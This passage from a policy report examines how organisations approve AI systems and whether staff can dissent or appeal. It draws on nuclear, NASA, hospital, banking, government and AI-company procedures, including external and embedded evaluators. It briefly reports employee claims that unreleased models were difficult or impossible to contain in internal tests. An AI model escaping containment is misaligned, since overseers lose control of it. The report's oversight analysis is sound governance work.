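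The appeal body should send this record to the organisation's board of directors, along with the review board's reply to each reversal. The directors can look for patterns, such as one product line winning most of its appeals, without deciding the cases again. If a year passes with no appeals, they should ask why, because teams may have accepted every refusal or may have been afraid to object. The FDA lets device companies report retaliation to an ombudsman in confidence, and employees need at least as much protection, since their managers control their careers.

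### Do frontier AI developers publish an appeal route?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta do not say in their published frontier safety frameworks how a refused team can appeal, though they may have internal procedures. The closest published equivalent is Google's example policy for ordinary software, which lets a team take a dispute about its error budget to the chief technology officer.

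A team has less need of a formal appeal where the safety reviewers only advise, as they do at OpenAI, because it can try to persuade the executive who decides. But that executive may want the launch as much as the team does. If the executive refuses, the team can appeal only to the directors. After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, for instance, outsiders could not tell whether anyone who had worked on the model was able to dispute the test results, or whether anyone tried.

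## How can an approval be challenged?

In May the hospital's review board approves version 2.4 of the discharge assistant, which omitted something serious from one summary in 500. The project team got what it wanted, so it won't appeal, and neither will the vendor. A patient whose summary omits an allergy next winter might have objected, but doesn't yet know the assistant exists.

Suppose a pharmacist at the hospital is worried about patients who take ten or more medicines. Only 40 of the 500 summaries were for such patients. The doctors found no omissions in those 40, but that result is consistent with a true omission rate of up to about 7%. The board correctly applied its criterion, which is the same for all patients, but the pharmacist still thinks the approval was a mistake for this group.

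### Dissent, appeal and reports of a breach

The pharmacist could object in three ways, which organisations often confuse:

| | Dissent | Appeal against the approval | Report of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| When | Before the board decides | After the board decides | At any time |
| What the pharmacist might argue | The sample has too few patients on many medicines | The board should not have approved the assistant for these patients | The doctors scored drafts that somebody had already corrected |
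| Who should answer | The board, in its written decision | Someone who took no part in the decision | An investigator |
| Result if the pharmacist is right | The board changes or limits its decision | The approval is narrower, or the case goes back to the board | The hospital repeats the test and may discipline someone |

Nobody broke a rule here, so a hospital that only has a channel for reporting breaches gives the pharmacist no suitable way to object. Using that channel anyway would mean accusing colleagues of misconduct over an honest disagreement, which many people would rather not do.

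The hospital also has to decide who may appeal against an approval. Staff who will use the assistant or deal with its mistakes have a good claim to that right. Patients can't follow every decision, so the hospital could give a patient representative the same right.

### Differing professional opinions at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, has a separate procedure for each kind of objection. An employee who disagrees with a draft can formally refuse to concur and attach the reasons. Suspected wrongdoing goes to the Inspector General. For disagreement with an established position, the NRC has a procedure called a differing professional opinion, which has worked in roughly this way since 2004:

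1. The employee raises the matter informally with a supervisor. If that fails, the employee describes in writing the agency's view, their own view, and what could happen if the agency is wrong.
2. A programme manager checks that the submission qualifies and sends it to the director of the responsible office.
3. The director appoints a panel of people who had no part in the decision. The employee proposes names for one of the places.
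4. The panel interviews the employee, examines the evidence and writes a report with recommendations.
5. The director decides and explains the decision in writing.
6. The employee may appeal, in most cases to the Executive Director for Operations, the agency's most senior staff official.

The employee can also ask the NRC to publish the file with sensitive material removed. The procedure's main weakness is the fifth step, because the director often runs the office whose position is in dispute.

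Michael Peck, the NRC's former senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the procedure in July 2013 to argue that the plant should shut down until its owner showed that the equipment could withstand earthquakes on newly studied faults. The case, DPO-2013-002, was only the second that year. The panel disagreed with Peck, the director accepted its view, and the Executive Director rejected the appeal in September 2014. The plant kept running during those 14 months because filing an opinion doesn't suspend the decision.

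In an older case, from the early 1990s, an NRC engineer named Joram Hopenfeld questioned the rules that let plants run with cracked tubes in their steam generators. About a decade later, in 2001, a group from the agency's independent advisory committee found merit in some of Hopenfeld's concerns and recommended more work. The group did not call for the NRC to abandon the rules, but Hopenfeld's challenge changed what the agency studied.

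Staff have mixed feelings about these procedures. In an internal NRC study from 2018, many employees who had formally disagreed believed they had suffered for it, for example in their performance appraisals. The study doesn't establish how often managers retaliated, because people who lose an argument may blame it for unrelated setbacks. But colleagues who hear such stories may keep quiet even if no managers retaliated.

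### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA's procedure is quicker and starts closer to the decision. A project team member who disagrees with a decision can support it anyway or ask for a formal dissent, which must rest on a sound rationale and concern something important enough for higher management to decide. The two sides then write a joint document with the facts they agree on, their positions and their recommendations. It goes to the next level of management, and the level above that also receives notice. In an emergency the two sides can present the case orally and write it up later. Management records its decision and gives it to the dissenter, who can take the matter as far as the Administrator, the head of NASA.

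The joint document is worth copying. If the pharmacist and the board's chair had to write one, they would probably agree within an hour that the sample had 40 relevant patients and no omissions among them. They would then disagree only about how much risk to accept for those patients, which a third person could decide.

NASA's best-known recent example of recorded disagreement came before the space shuttle flight of July 2006. Falling foam had destroyed the shuttle Columbia three years earlier, and engineers still worried about foam on part of the fuel tank. NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recorded a "no-go". They did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The Administrator, Michael Griffin, accepted the risk to the vehicle. Anyone can see from the record who objected, why, and who overruled them. The shuttle returned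 safely, though one safe flight is very little evidence of whether Griffin was right.

A written procedure doesn't make people willing to use it. Consultants surveyed NASA's staff in 2004, after the Columbia accident, and found that staff did not feel fully comfortable raising safety concerns with management. The survey predates the current version of the procedure, so it can't show whether staff trust the procedure now.

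### Staff channels at Anthropic and OpenAI

AI developers concentrate on reports that a policy was breached. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises staff a way to report possible noncompliance, anonymously or by name. Reports can go to more than one recipient, including an executive who doesn't work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, and complaints about that officer go to a board member. The company must investigate promptly, document what it finds and protect the person who reported. In March 2026 Anthropic published an update to its detailed reporting policy that adds channels and lets employees ask informally whether something might be a violation.

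AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in AI companies, analysed an earlier version and noted that it was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy. It covered breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy and left other misconduct to policies that were not yet public.

It would not help someone in the pharmacist's position. Suppose the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who make the final decision, consider an ambiguous test result carefully and approve the model. An employee who thinks they misread the result has no breach to report, because the policy leaves that judgement to those two officials. The outside review that Anthropic commissions about once a year has the same limit, since it covers whether the company followed its procedures, not whether the outcomes were right.

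The internal comments on Anthropic's draft Risk Reports are closer to dissent. In February 2026 the policy required comments from "separate internal reviewers", but the slightly looser version 3.4, in force since July, only commits Anthropic to soliciting comprehensive internal feedback. Neither version requires the decision-makers to answer an objection in writing.

The full evidence may also reach fewer employees. Under version 3.0, all staff with regular clearance were to get unredacted Risk Reports. Under version 3.4, at least 200 employees are to get them, and the rest get a minimally redacted copy. There are good security reasons for this, but the policy relies on employees to complain if the public report hides too much, and only people who have read both the public and unredacted reports can tell whether it does.

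OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as written, goes slightly further. Any employee may raise concerns about possible violations of the framework "or about its implementation" under the company's Raising Concerns Policy, which was published in 2024 and includes an anonymous hotline. A bad judgement about a model could count as poor implementation. But OpenAI promises corrective action only for substantiated noncompliance, so an employee who objects to a judgement the framework permits has no assurance that anyone will reconsider it.

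### California's anonymous channel

SB 53, the California law on frontier developers, took effect in January 2026 and comes closer to covering disagreement. Large developers must give certain employees an anonymous way to report either a violation of the law or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. An employee could use the second ground against an approval even if it broke no law or company policy.

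The company must update the person each month on its investigation and response, and share the reports with its officers and directors at least quarterly. It may not retaliate against an employee who has reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, including one who reports it to the state's Attorney General or a federal authority.

The law protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on a product team may not be covered. A catastrophic risk means, roughly, that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars of damage. An objection that a model misleads users about its work would usually fall short of that. The company must investigate and report back, but it doesn't have to reconsider or delay the release. Directors who learn of a concern from a quarterly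 summary may read it two months after the launch.

### Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports

External reviewers might be able to challenge an approval that staff can't reopen. Anthropic commits to at least one full external review when a Risk Report covers models over its AI research threshold and the public redactions would stop a reader from assessing the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review in other cases, and it must approve the choice of reviewer. Anthropic may remove material from the reviewers' version only where the law requires it or where necessary to protect its legal rights. Reviewers may publish their disagreements and say whether the public redactions are reasonable, as long as they don't disclose confidential information.

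The timing of external review makes it hard to use to challenge an approval. Reviewers get the report within a week of the board and the Trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. By then, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have usually made their decision. Anthropic says it will try to hold the external review before the board's.

METR (2026) read the unredacted text of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published a review of it in March 2026. In May, METR reviewed a section of the February Risk Report that argued that the risk of catastrophe from such a model automating research was very low. METR wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." It had seen five redacted passages and a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

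METR criticised the argument, but the conclusion could still be true. In a formal appeal, the natural response would be to send the case back for a better argument. METR's review could not do that, and customers had already been using the model for about three months.

Anthropic has since revised at least one of its own judgements. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's August 2026 Risk Report downgraded a verdict from February. The Risk Report also disclosed that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The disclosure counts in Anthropic's favour, but it also supports a worry raised by the research group GovAI. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* welcomes Risk Reports but notes that they still rely largely on what the company reports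 about itself.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Evaluators who work inside a company can check more of that for themselves. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that METR's staff had begun to receive access like an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people have company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic can't veto their reports, as Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) also notes. It can, however, require some redactions.

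METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out three weeks later, was a test of how much those redactions matter. It states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that the material could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and describe the important redactions in general terms. In its pilot with four companies that spring, METR had reported almost no redactions that mattered to its conclusions. Because METR disclosed the redactions, readers of the November assessment know that they have to take more on trust.

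OpenAI announced in mid-November that it has agreements with four "embedded assessors" (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire), each of which works within an agreed scope.

| | May see | May publish | May stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| External reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The report, with only legally necessary redactions | Their disagreements and their view of the redactions | Nothing |
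| METR's resident staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Their findings, after any redactions Anthropic requires | Nothing |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Material within each agreed scope | Their findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential details and ask for a delay | Nothing that OpenAI has announced |

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few people and close social ties to AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. The essay appeared in September, before METR's staff moved in. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably require METR to step aside.

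The point about authority seems right. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes including embedded evaluators in future legislation, which would answer this objection if the law also protected their access. The point about independence is harder to settle, because the people who understand these models best have often worked or socialised with the people who build them.

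Paid evaluators have another conflict of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators and has acknowledged that pooled or government funding would be better. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports wider doubts about the field's independence and the state of its science.

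An evaluator based in the company's offices may help a dissenting employee more than a hotline does. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic expects embedded evaluators to follow deployment decisions and speak directly to staff. An employee worried by a test result could show it to an evaluator who understands it and can publish a view. That isn't an appeal, but the objection would at least reach someone who doesn't work for the company. Anthropic concedes that no standards yet exist for what such evaluators may see or how they should report it.

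So far, the US government has been the outside party with the clearest power to stop a release. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that the White House asked OpenAI to delay the broad release of GPT-5.6, after a directive had forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models. Employees can't rely on government intervention as an appeal route, because neither company's policy gives them a way to invoke it.

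### Do staff doubts reach the decision?

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some thought researchers could fix the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees told Axios they feared that executives would choose profits over safety.

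Anonymous sources who talk to a reporter aren't a random sample of staff, so the article can't show how common these doubts are. It also doesn't make clear whether the sources tried an internal channel first. But their reported objection is that executives may misjudge the risks. A channel for reporting breaches doesn't cover that, and SB 53 covers it only for employees who have the right job and can describe a specific danger. Other staff have left. In February, Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026) described a week in which researchers quit both companies, one of them citing ethical concerns. A resignation may draw attention to a problem, but it also removes someone who might have objected to the next decision.

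The companies seem to have heard some of the concern. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic announced its pause on general releases six days after the article (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Six days is too short to conclude that the article caused the pause, and Anthropic had already told Axios about a delay to a recent model's training. The doubts may well have reached Amodei through ordinary conversation. If so, staff influence depended on a chief executive who was willing to listen, and a formal route is supposed to remove that dependence.

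A pause on public release does not affect approval for internal use. Anthropic's August report described an unreleased "Model 2" that staff used heavily for coding and generating data, and that the company had no plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Since outsiders would have no launch to object to, employees and resident evaluators are almost the only people who could challenge that use.

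### Should a serious dissent delay a release?

Neither the NRC nor NASA stops automatically when somebody dissents, but NASA resolves most disagreements before launch. An AI release is more like a launch than a running power plant. A company can't take back a model's weights once it has published them, and even a model it can withdraw may do harm in the first few days, so a short wait is more valuable before a release than after it.

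Whether waiting is worthwhile depends partly on how often dissenters are right. Suppose each serious dissent holds a release for ten working days and one in twenty uncovers a real problem. The organisation then accepts 200 working days of delay for each problem it catches. That much delay is worthwhile if the problem is a model that would help someone attack a hospital network, but not if it is a clumsy chatbot. Delay can also keep a useful model from the public.

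An automatic hold could also make dissent rarer. If one engineer's objection delays a launch, colleagues will know who objected, and the next engineer may say nothing. Letting an ombudsman or a resident evaluator file the dissent on the engineer's behalf would help. People might also use holds to stall a product they dislike for other reasons, so it seems sensible to require specific evidence and the support of a second qualified person, and to allow only one hold for each issue and version.

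The hold should end when the decision-maker answers the objection in writing, or after a fixed time if someone senior signs to proceed without an answer. Staff could file and argue a dissent about using a new frontier model to help build its successors during Anthropic's existing 14-day wait, without adding any delay. But waiting for a full external review, for which reviewers have 30 days, would postpone every release by about a month.

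An organisation can often act on an objection without delaying the whole release. The hospital could start using version 2.4 for most patients and have doctors write the summaries for anyone on ten or more medicines. To rule out an omission rate of 1% for that group, it would need about 300 summaries without an omission. The group accounts for 40 in every 500 discharges, so finding 300 cases would mean going through about 3,750 past records. That is tedious, but the hospital could use the assistant for everyone else in the meantime.

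## How do hospitals, banks, agencies and other companies review AI?

Hadley and colleagues gave the first detailed account of how review boards work in practice, from interviews they held between July and September 2023. Eight of their 17 interviewees worked somewhere with a board. Two of these boards were in finance and four in health:

| | Finance (2 boards) | Health (4 boards) |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Model risk officers, as part of their job | Clinicians, statisticians, lawyers and others, mostly volunteers |
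| What they review | Every model, more closely if the risk is higher | Everything at two, only documents at one, and only what developers bring at another |
| Who decides | The board, by consensus | The board by majority, the board unanimously, its co-chairs, or somebody else |
| Time to approve | Almost none for low-risk models, up to a month for complex ones | More than a year in one case, for tools connected to electronic health records |

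The other two boards, one in government and one in a technology company, could only advise.

Ten interviewees said that integration with existing checks, such as those for privacy or financial risk, made internal governance work, and six mentioned support from leaders. Thirteen saw conflict with profit as an obstacle, and six had trouble enforcing responsibility, especially where the board couldn't refuse a system.

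These are opinions, because no interviewee could name a level of performance that would count as success. Some boards counted reviews or approvals. One finance board looked for an absence of public failures, but a careless board could also avoid those for years by luck. The researchers sought out people who were likely to take part in responsible AI work, so the organisations they heard about may be better run than average. They compared the boards' members, scope and voting rules, but not their written refusals or appeals.

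A larger survey of US hospitals, conducted in 2023, suggests that many do much less. Nong and colleagues analysed the responses in *Health Affairs* in January 2025. About 65% of the hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked a model's accuracy on their own patients' data, and 44% had checked for bias. The 39% that had not checked accuracy this way could not have applied a criterion like the discharge assistant's, which requires a test on local records.

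### Duke Health's checkpoints

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, has run a central review of clinical algorithms since January 2021. Bedoya and colleagues, who described it in a medical informatics journal in 2022, reported that it was managing 52 models. A model goes through four stages, and the oversight committee examines the evidence before it moves to the next:

1. The team develops the model and tests it on past records.
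2. The model runs silently, which means that it processes current patients' data but the staff treating them don't see the results.
3. A limited group of staff uses it, and the team measures whether it helps.
4. The hospital deploys it generally and keeps monitoring it.

The third stage can show whether doctors notice omissions in the discharge assistant's drafts, which the 600-summary test could not because it scored unedited drafts. If doctors notice most omissions, the assistant is safer than its score suggests, but if they come to trust the drafts and stop checking, it may be more dangerous than a slightly worse tool whose drafts they read carefully.

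In 2024 Duke's staff published a guide to make reviews more objective. It describes the evidence they look for on clinical value and safety, fairness, ease of use, transparency and legal compliance. Someone still has to choose the passing scores for each model, since a limit on false alarms from a sepsis warning would be meaningless for a scheduling tool.

### Mount Sinai's committees

Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) divides decisions about AI tools among several bodies in the New York hospital group. An AI Review Board must approve tools for patient care, billing and service coding. Tools for hiring, promoting or dismissing staff go to an AI Executive Committee, which consults the company's lawyers. The office that protects research subjects handles research tools, and department leaders decide on most of the rest. Each approval covers one intended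 use, and a material change to the tool or its use calls for a new evaluation.

The definition of an AI tool is a weak point in this otherwise clear remit. It covers software that "can independently change its own analytical methods" and uses AI or other advanced algorithms. Read literally, this excludes the many clinical models that stay fixed until the vendor updates them. Mount Sinai can't have meant that, because it gives diagnostic tools and risk models as examples of AI, but a team that wanted to avoid review could still cite the definition.

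The policy's criteria are also loose. Reviewers must find a tool "effective for its intended use" and consider how it limits bias. The tool's sponsor should keep written benchmarks or tests, but the policy sets no passing scores and doesn't require sponsors to set their own before testing. It also doesn't require written reasons for a refusal or give the sponsor a way to appeal.

Mount Sinai has stricter rules after approval. For the first 24 months, the sponsor and department leader must review tools for patient care, billing and employment at least quarterly and report to the committee that approved them. A committee can suspend a tool while it investigates a complaint, but it may be the same committee that approved the tool. The complaints procedure also mainly covers violations and misuse rather than disagreements with the committee's judgement.

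If Mount Sinai had 50 such tools in their first two years, staff would have to complete 200 quarterly reviews a year. The hospital system has announced plans to evaluate a commercial platform for monitoring its AI centrally, according to the Business Wire press release *Mount Sinai Health System Partners with Signal 1 to Strengthen AI Governance*.

### Effective challenge in banks

In 2011 US regulators issued SR 11-7, detailed guidance on how banks should check their models. It asked for "effective challenge", which means that objective, knowledgeable people examine a model critically and have enough influence to get it changed.

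Suppose a bank builds a model to predict which small businesses will repay a loan. Validators who did not build the model and have no stake in its approval question its assumptions and test it on loans that the developers didn't use. They find that it underestimates defaults by restaurants. Under SR 11-7, control staff were supposed to have the authority to restrict a model's use, so they could have stopped the bank from using it for restaurants. Much like the hospital with its 60-day waiver, they could also let the bank use a model temporarily before validation was complete, subject to checks such as a deadline for finishing the work and limits on use in the meantime.

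A bank's validators can also learn whether they were right, because most of the borrowers either repair their finances or default within a few years, and the bank can compare those results with the forecasts. A hospital, by contrast, may never find out which omission from a summary harmed a patient.

On 17 April 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced SR 11-7 with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew several related documents, including a 1997 bulletin on examining credit-scoring models, as listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

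The new guidance keeps effective challenge, and challengers should still have expertise, independence and enough standing to bring about changes. But it is less specific about how they should use that standing. A bank with an urgent business need may use a model before validation if it gives more attention to the model's limitations, informs the relevant people and chooses suitable controls. The guidance no longer mentions a deadline for completing the validation. It also puts less weight on validators' position in the organisation, on the grounds that the rigour of their work matters more. That is true of any single review, but validators who report to the head of lending may find it harder to stay rigorous.

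The regulators wanted banks to match their checks to the risk, and they expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They say they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, although they can still act against unsafe practices or breaches of the law. Validators who object to a launch can therefore no longer argue that examiners will fault the bank merely for ignoring the guidance.

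The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents. In November the OCC (2026), which regulates national banks, partly filled this gap with a framework to help examiners assess banks' use of these systems. The framework does not create new expectations for banks, Newsroom America reported on 4 November. The OCC suggests classifying systems by the harm they could do rather than by their sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may need tighter control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents.

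Neither the 2011 guidance nor its replacement describes a way for a model's developers to appeal. The replacement does recommend keeping records of validators' recommendations, the responses to them and any exceptions, so an auditor could at least see how a dispute ended.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

Most US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, issued in April 2025 by the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB). It requires minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, including testing before deployment, an impact assessment and human oversight. AI is high-impact if its output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. Since April 2026, agencies have had to stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply.

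Whether a system counts as high-impact depends largely on the words "principal basis". Suppose a veterans' hospital wants a discharge assistant, and a doctor edits every draft. The project team could argue that the doctor's judgement, not the draft, is the principal basis for the patient's later care. But under the memo, a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OMB lists categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact. An official who thinks a system in one of them is an exception must document this for the agency's chief AI officer, who can reverse the finding at any time.

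Agencies can read the definition of "high-impact" AI narrowly. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the government's personnel agency thinks AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably isn't high-impact. Mount Sinai requires the Executive Committee's written consent before anyone uses AI to screen applicants.

An independent reviewer must examine a high-impact system before an official accepts its risks. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is responsible for the results of the programme that will use the system. As in Canada, that official usually wants the system. Small pilots certified by the chief AI officer are exempt from the minimum practices.

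The chief AI officer may also waive a minimum practice for a particular system after finding in writing that following it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that this process dates from the previous administration and that OMB added a requirement to disclose waivers publicly. Agencies must publish a justification with each waiver, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. They don't have to publish reasons for refusing a system. The memo provides appeals for people affected by AI-enabled decisions, but not for a team whose system the agency turns down.

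The Department of Homeland Security has gone further with waivers. FedScoop's *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (2026) reports that a directive in force since September lets the department's chief AI officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its bans on particular uses such as improper large-scale surveillance. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that these waivers need no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

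Homeland Security's waivers must be consistent with the law and government-wide policy, so OMB's publication requirement should still apply when the department waives a minimum practice. But if Bowman is right, the public might never learn that the chief AI officer had lifted one of the department's own bans.

Other agencies have been slow to set up basic AI governance. OMB gave large agencies 90 days to convene an AI governance board. Well over a year later, the Small Business Administration's inspector general found that the agency still needed a board and a better way to classify high-impact uses (FedScoop, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, 2026).

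### Australia's pilot and a handbook for US cities

Australia's government tried out an assurance framework with a more structured record. Its page *Internal review and next steps* required a legal adviser to sign a statement saying whether they were satisfied that the use was lawful. The project team then listed every medium or high risk and every assessment question it had answered "no", so that these answers weren't overlooked when the decision was made.

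An internal governance body reviewed the list. It could accept medium risks, recommend ways to reduce them, or decline to accept a risk and recommend against going ahead. If a high risk remained, the agency had to consider an external review but didn't have to commission one. If it did, it had to respond to each of the reviewers' recommendations but could proceed without adopting them. The framework's review steps included no appeal.

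US cities and counties often have only a few people to review AI. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies unrelated to the research group GovAI, offers them a template, Digital Government Hub's *AI Governance Handbook*. A review starts when a department asks to buy an AI system or a vendor updates one. The chief AI officer classifies the risk, mainly by how much harm the system could do and whether people can opt out. The department completes an impact assessment, the vendor supplies a fact sheet, and the officer approves or denies the request. The chief information officer can send a case to a committee of the city council.

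The handbook relies on judgement to classify risk, whereas Canada's federal questionnaire produces a score. In its example, a chatbot that explains how to apply for welfare could be medium or high risk, depending on the context. When in doubt, the officer should choose the higher level and carry out a full review. That is more cautious than Canada's instruction to give unknown answers the lowest score.

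The officer has a lot of power under this template, since the same person writes the policy, classifies the system, runs the assessment and decides. In notes on an earlier version, San José's *AI Policy Manual*, city staff suggest that an agency without a chief AI officer could give the role to its privacy or security chief. This is realistic for a small city, but some people Hadley and colleagues interviewed warned that a single decision-maker may have too much work, a conflict of interest or gaps in expertise. The review may also stop if that person leaves.

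The city publishes the impact assessment and the fact sheet after an approval, but the handbook doesn't call for publication after a refusal. Another city considering the same product would therefore learn of an approval but not of a refusal. The handbook's seven review steps also don't include written reasons for the department or an appeal.

### Published advice to the West Midlands Police

Since 2019, an ethics committee in England has advised West Midlands Police and the region's elected police and crime commissioner on data projects, including tools that predict crime. Its members come from outside the force. The committee publishes its objections, its minutes and many of the papers it considers, but the chief constable makes the operational decisions and may reject its advice.

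In 2020 the developers of a tool for predicting serious violence told the committee that they had found a coding error. They had earlier reported that up to 75% of the people the tool flagged would commit such an offence. After they corrected the error, the figure was below 20%. The committee unanimously rejected the plan to continue with the tool in its existing form. *Wired* reported this in August 2020, using the committee's published papers.

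The developers found the error themselves, so the case doesn't show that the committee is good at detecting faults. But the advice was public, so if the police had gone ahead, anyone could have asked them to explain.

### Microsoft and IBM

Microsoft staff must report a project for a "sensitive uses" review if it could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI runs the review, which is separate from decisions on frontier models under the company's Frontier Governance Framework. According to Microsoft's 2024 transparency report, staff had submitted more than 900 cases since 2019, nearly 300 of them in 2023. These totals suggest that teams use the process, but they don't measure how often it changes or stops a project.

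The three triggers determine only which projects get extra attention. To determine which ones pass, the 2022 version of Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard calls for product teams to define "Responsible Release Criteria" for a system's performance and errors. A team can write a precise criterion, and an auditor can check whether the system met it. But a team under pressure to launch has an obvious reason to choose an easy criterion.

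Microsoft has explained at least one refusal. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said the company had turned down a California police force that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras. He said the system would lead police to stop innocent women and people from minorities more often, because its training data was mostly pictures of white men. The police force could have tested or disputed that specific reason, although Smith gave it in a speech and not in a decision letter.

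IBM divides AI review between a central AI Ethics Board and representatives in each business unit, who assess projects first and refer the difficult ones to the board. IBM describes the board as a decision-making body for the company, which would give it more authority than an outside advisory group.

A loose criterion leaves a company room to interpret it, as one of IBM's best-known limits shows. In June 2020, IBM told Congress that it no longer offered "general purpose" facial recognition. Three years later, The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics platform that would include matching faces. IBM replied that the platform was not general-purpose and that police would not use it for mass surveillance. IBM may be right, but its 2020 statement didn't define "general purpose", so outsiders couldn't use it to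 check IBM's answer.

### Automated risk review at Meta

Until 2025, Meta's human reviewers assessed most new features for risks to privacy, young people and society, and a team generally needed their agreement to launch. On 31 May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that identifies the risks and sets requirements. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. Human reviewers assess a project if it raises new risks or the team asks for a review.

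Meta told NPR it was automating only low-risk decisions and would keep using human expertise for novel and complex issues. But NPR's documents showed the company was considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. After the story appeared, Meta added that it audits the automated decisions.

Automated review treats identical answers identically, doesn't leave teams waiting for months, and can record every requirement it sets. If the rules are good, it could also free reviewers for harder cases. But it depends on the team's answers, as Canada's questionnaire does. If a team doesn't realize that a "minor change to recommendations" would show strangers' posts to 13-year-olds, it won't mention this on the form, whereas a human reviewer might notice. The audits could catch such omissions only by comparing a sample of the answers with the actual products,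 and Meta didn't specify in its reply whether they do.

### The systems compared

Most of these organisations have thought more about who approves a system than about what to tell a team when they refuse one. The appeals column covers only appeals by the refused team.

| System | Criteria | Remit | Written reasons | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duke Health | Published guide to the evidence required | Committee controls the move from each stage to the next | Unclear | Unclear |
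| Mount Sinai | "Effective for its intended use", with the sponsor's own benchmarks | Depends on the use. Committees approve and can suspend | Not required for a refusal | None in the policy |
| US banks | Each bank sets its own performance limits | Validators should have the standing to get changes made | Records of recommendations, responses and exceptions | None in the guidance |
| US federal agencies | Minimum practices without passing scores | Chief AI officer can reclassify systems and grant waivers, and a programme official may accept the risk | Public for waivers, not for refusals | None in the memo |
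| Australia's pilot | Risk ratings and yes/no questions | Governance body accepts medium risks or recommends against the project | Recommendations recorded | None in the review steps |
| US city template | Risk level, by judgement | Chief AI officer decides, sometimes with the council | Not required for a refusal | None in the review steps |
| West Midlands Police | Committee's judgement | Advice only | Published | Little need, since the police may reject the advice |
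| Microsoft | Three triggers for review, and release criteria set by the team | Central office reviews sensitive uses | Public in at least one case | Unclear |
| IBM | Broad principles and some public limits | Business units first, then a central board that can decide | Unclear | Unclear |
| Meta | Answers to a questionnaire | Mostly automated, with people for new risks | Team receives a list of risks and requirements | Team can ask for a human review |

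## Do clear criteria, reasons and appeals improve decisions?

Most of the organisations described so far could easily add written refusals and an appeal to their reviews. Whether they should depends on what they would gain. These changes might help a board make better decisions, make the people it refuses more willing to accept its decisions, or make bad decisions easier for outsiders to spot. An organisation can get one of these benefits without the others, and one can undermine another. For example, if a hospital board wrongly refuses a good system in a courteous, well-argued letter, the project team may accept the refusal and never appeal, so nobody finds the mistake.

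### Studies of AI review itself

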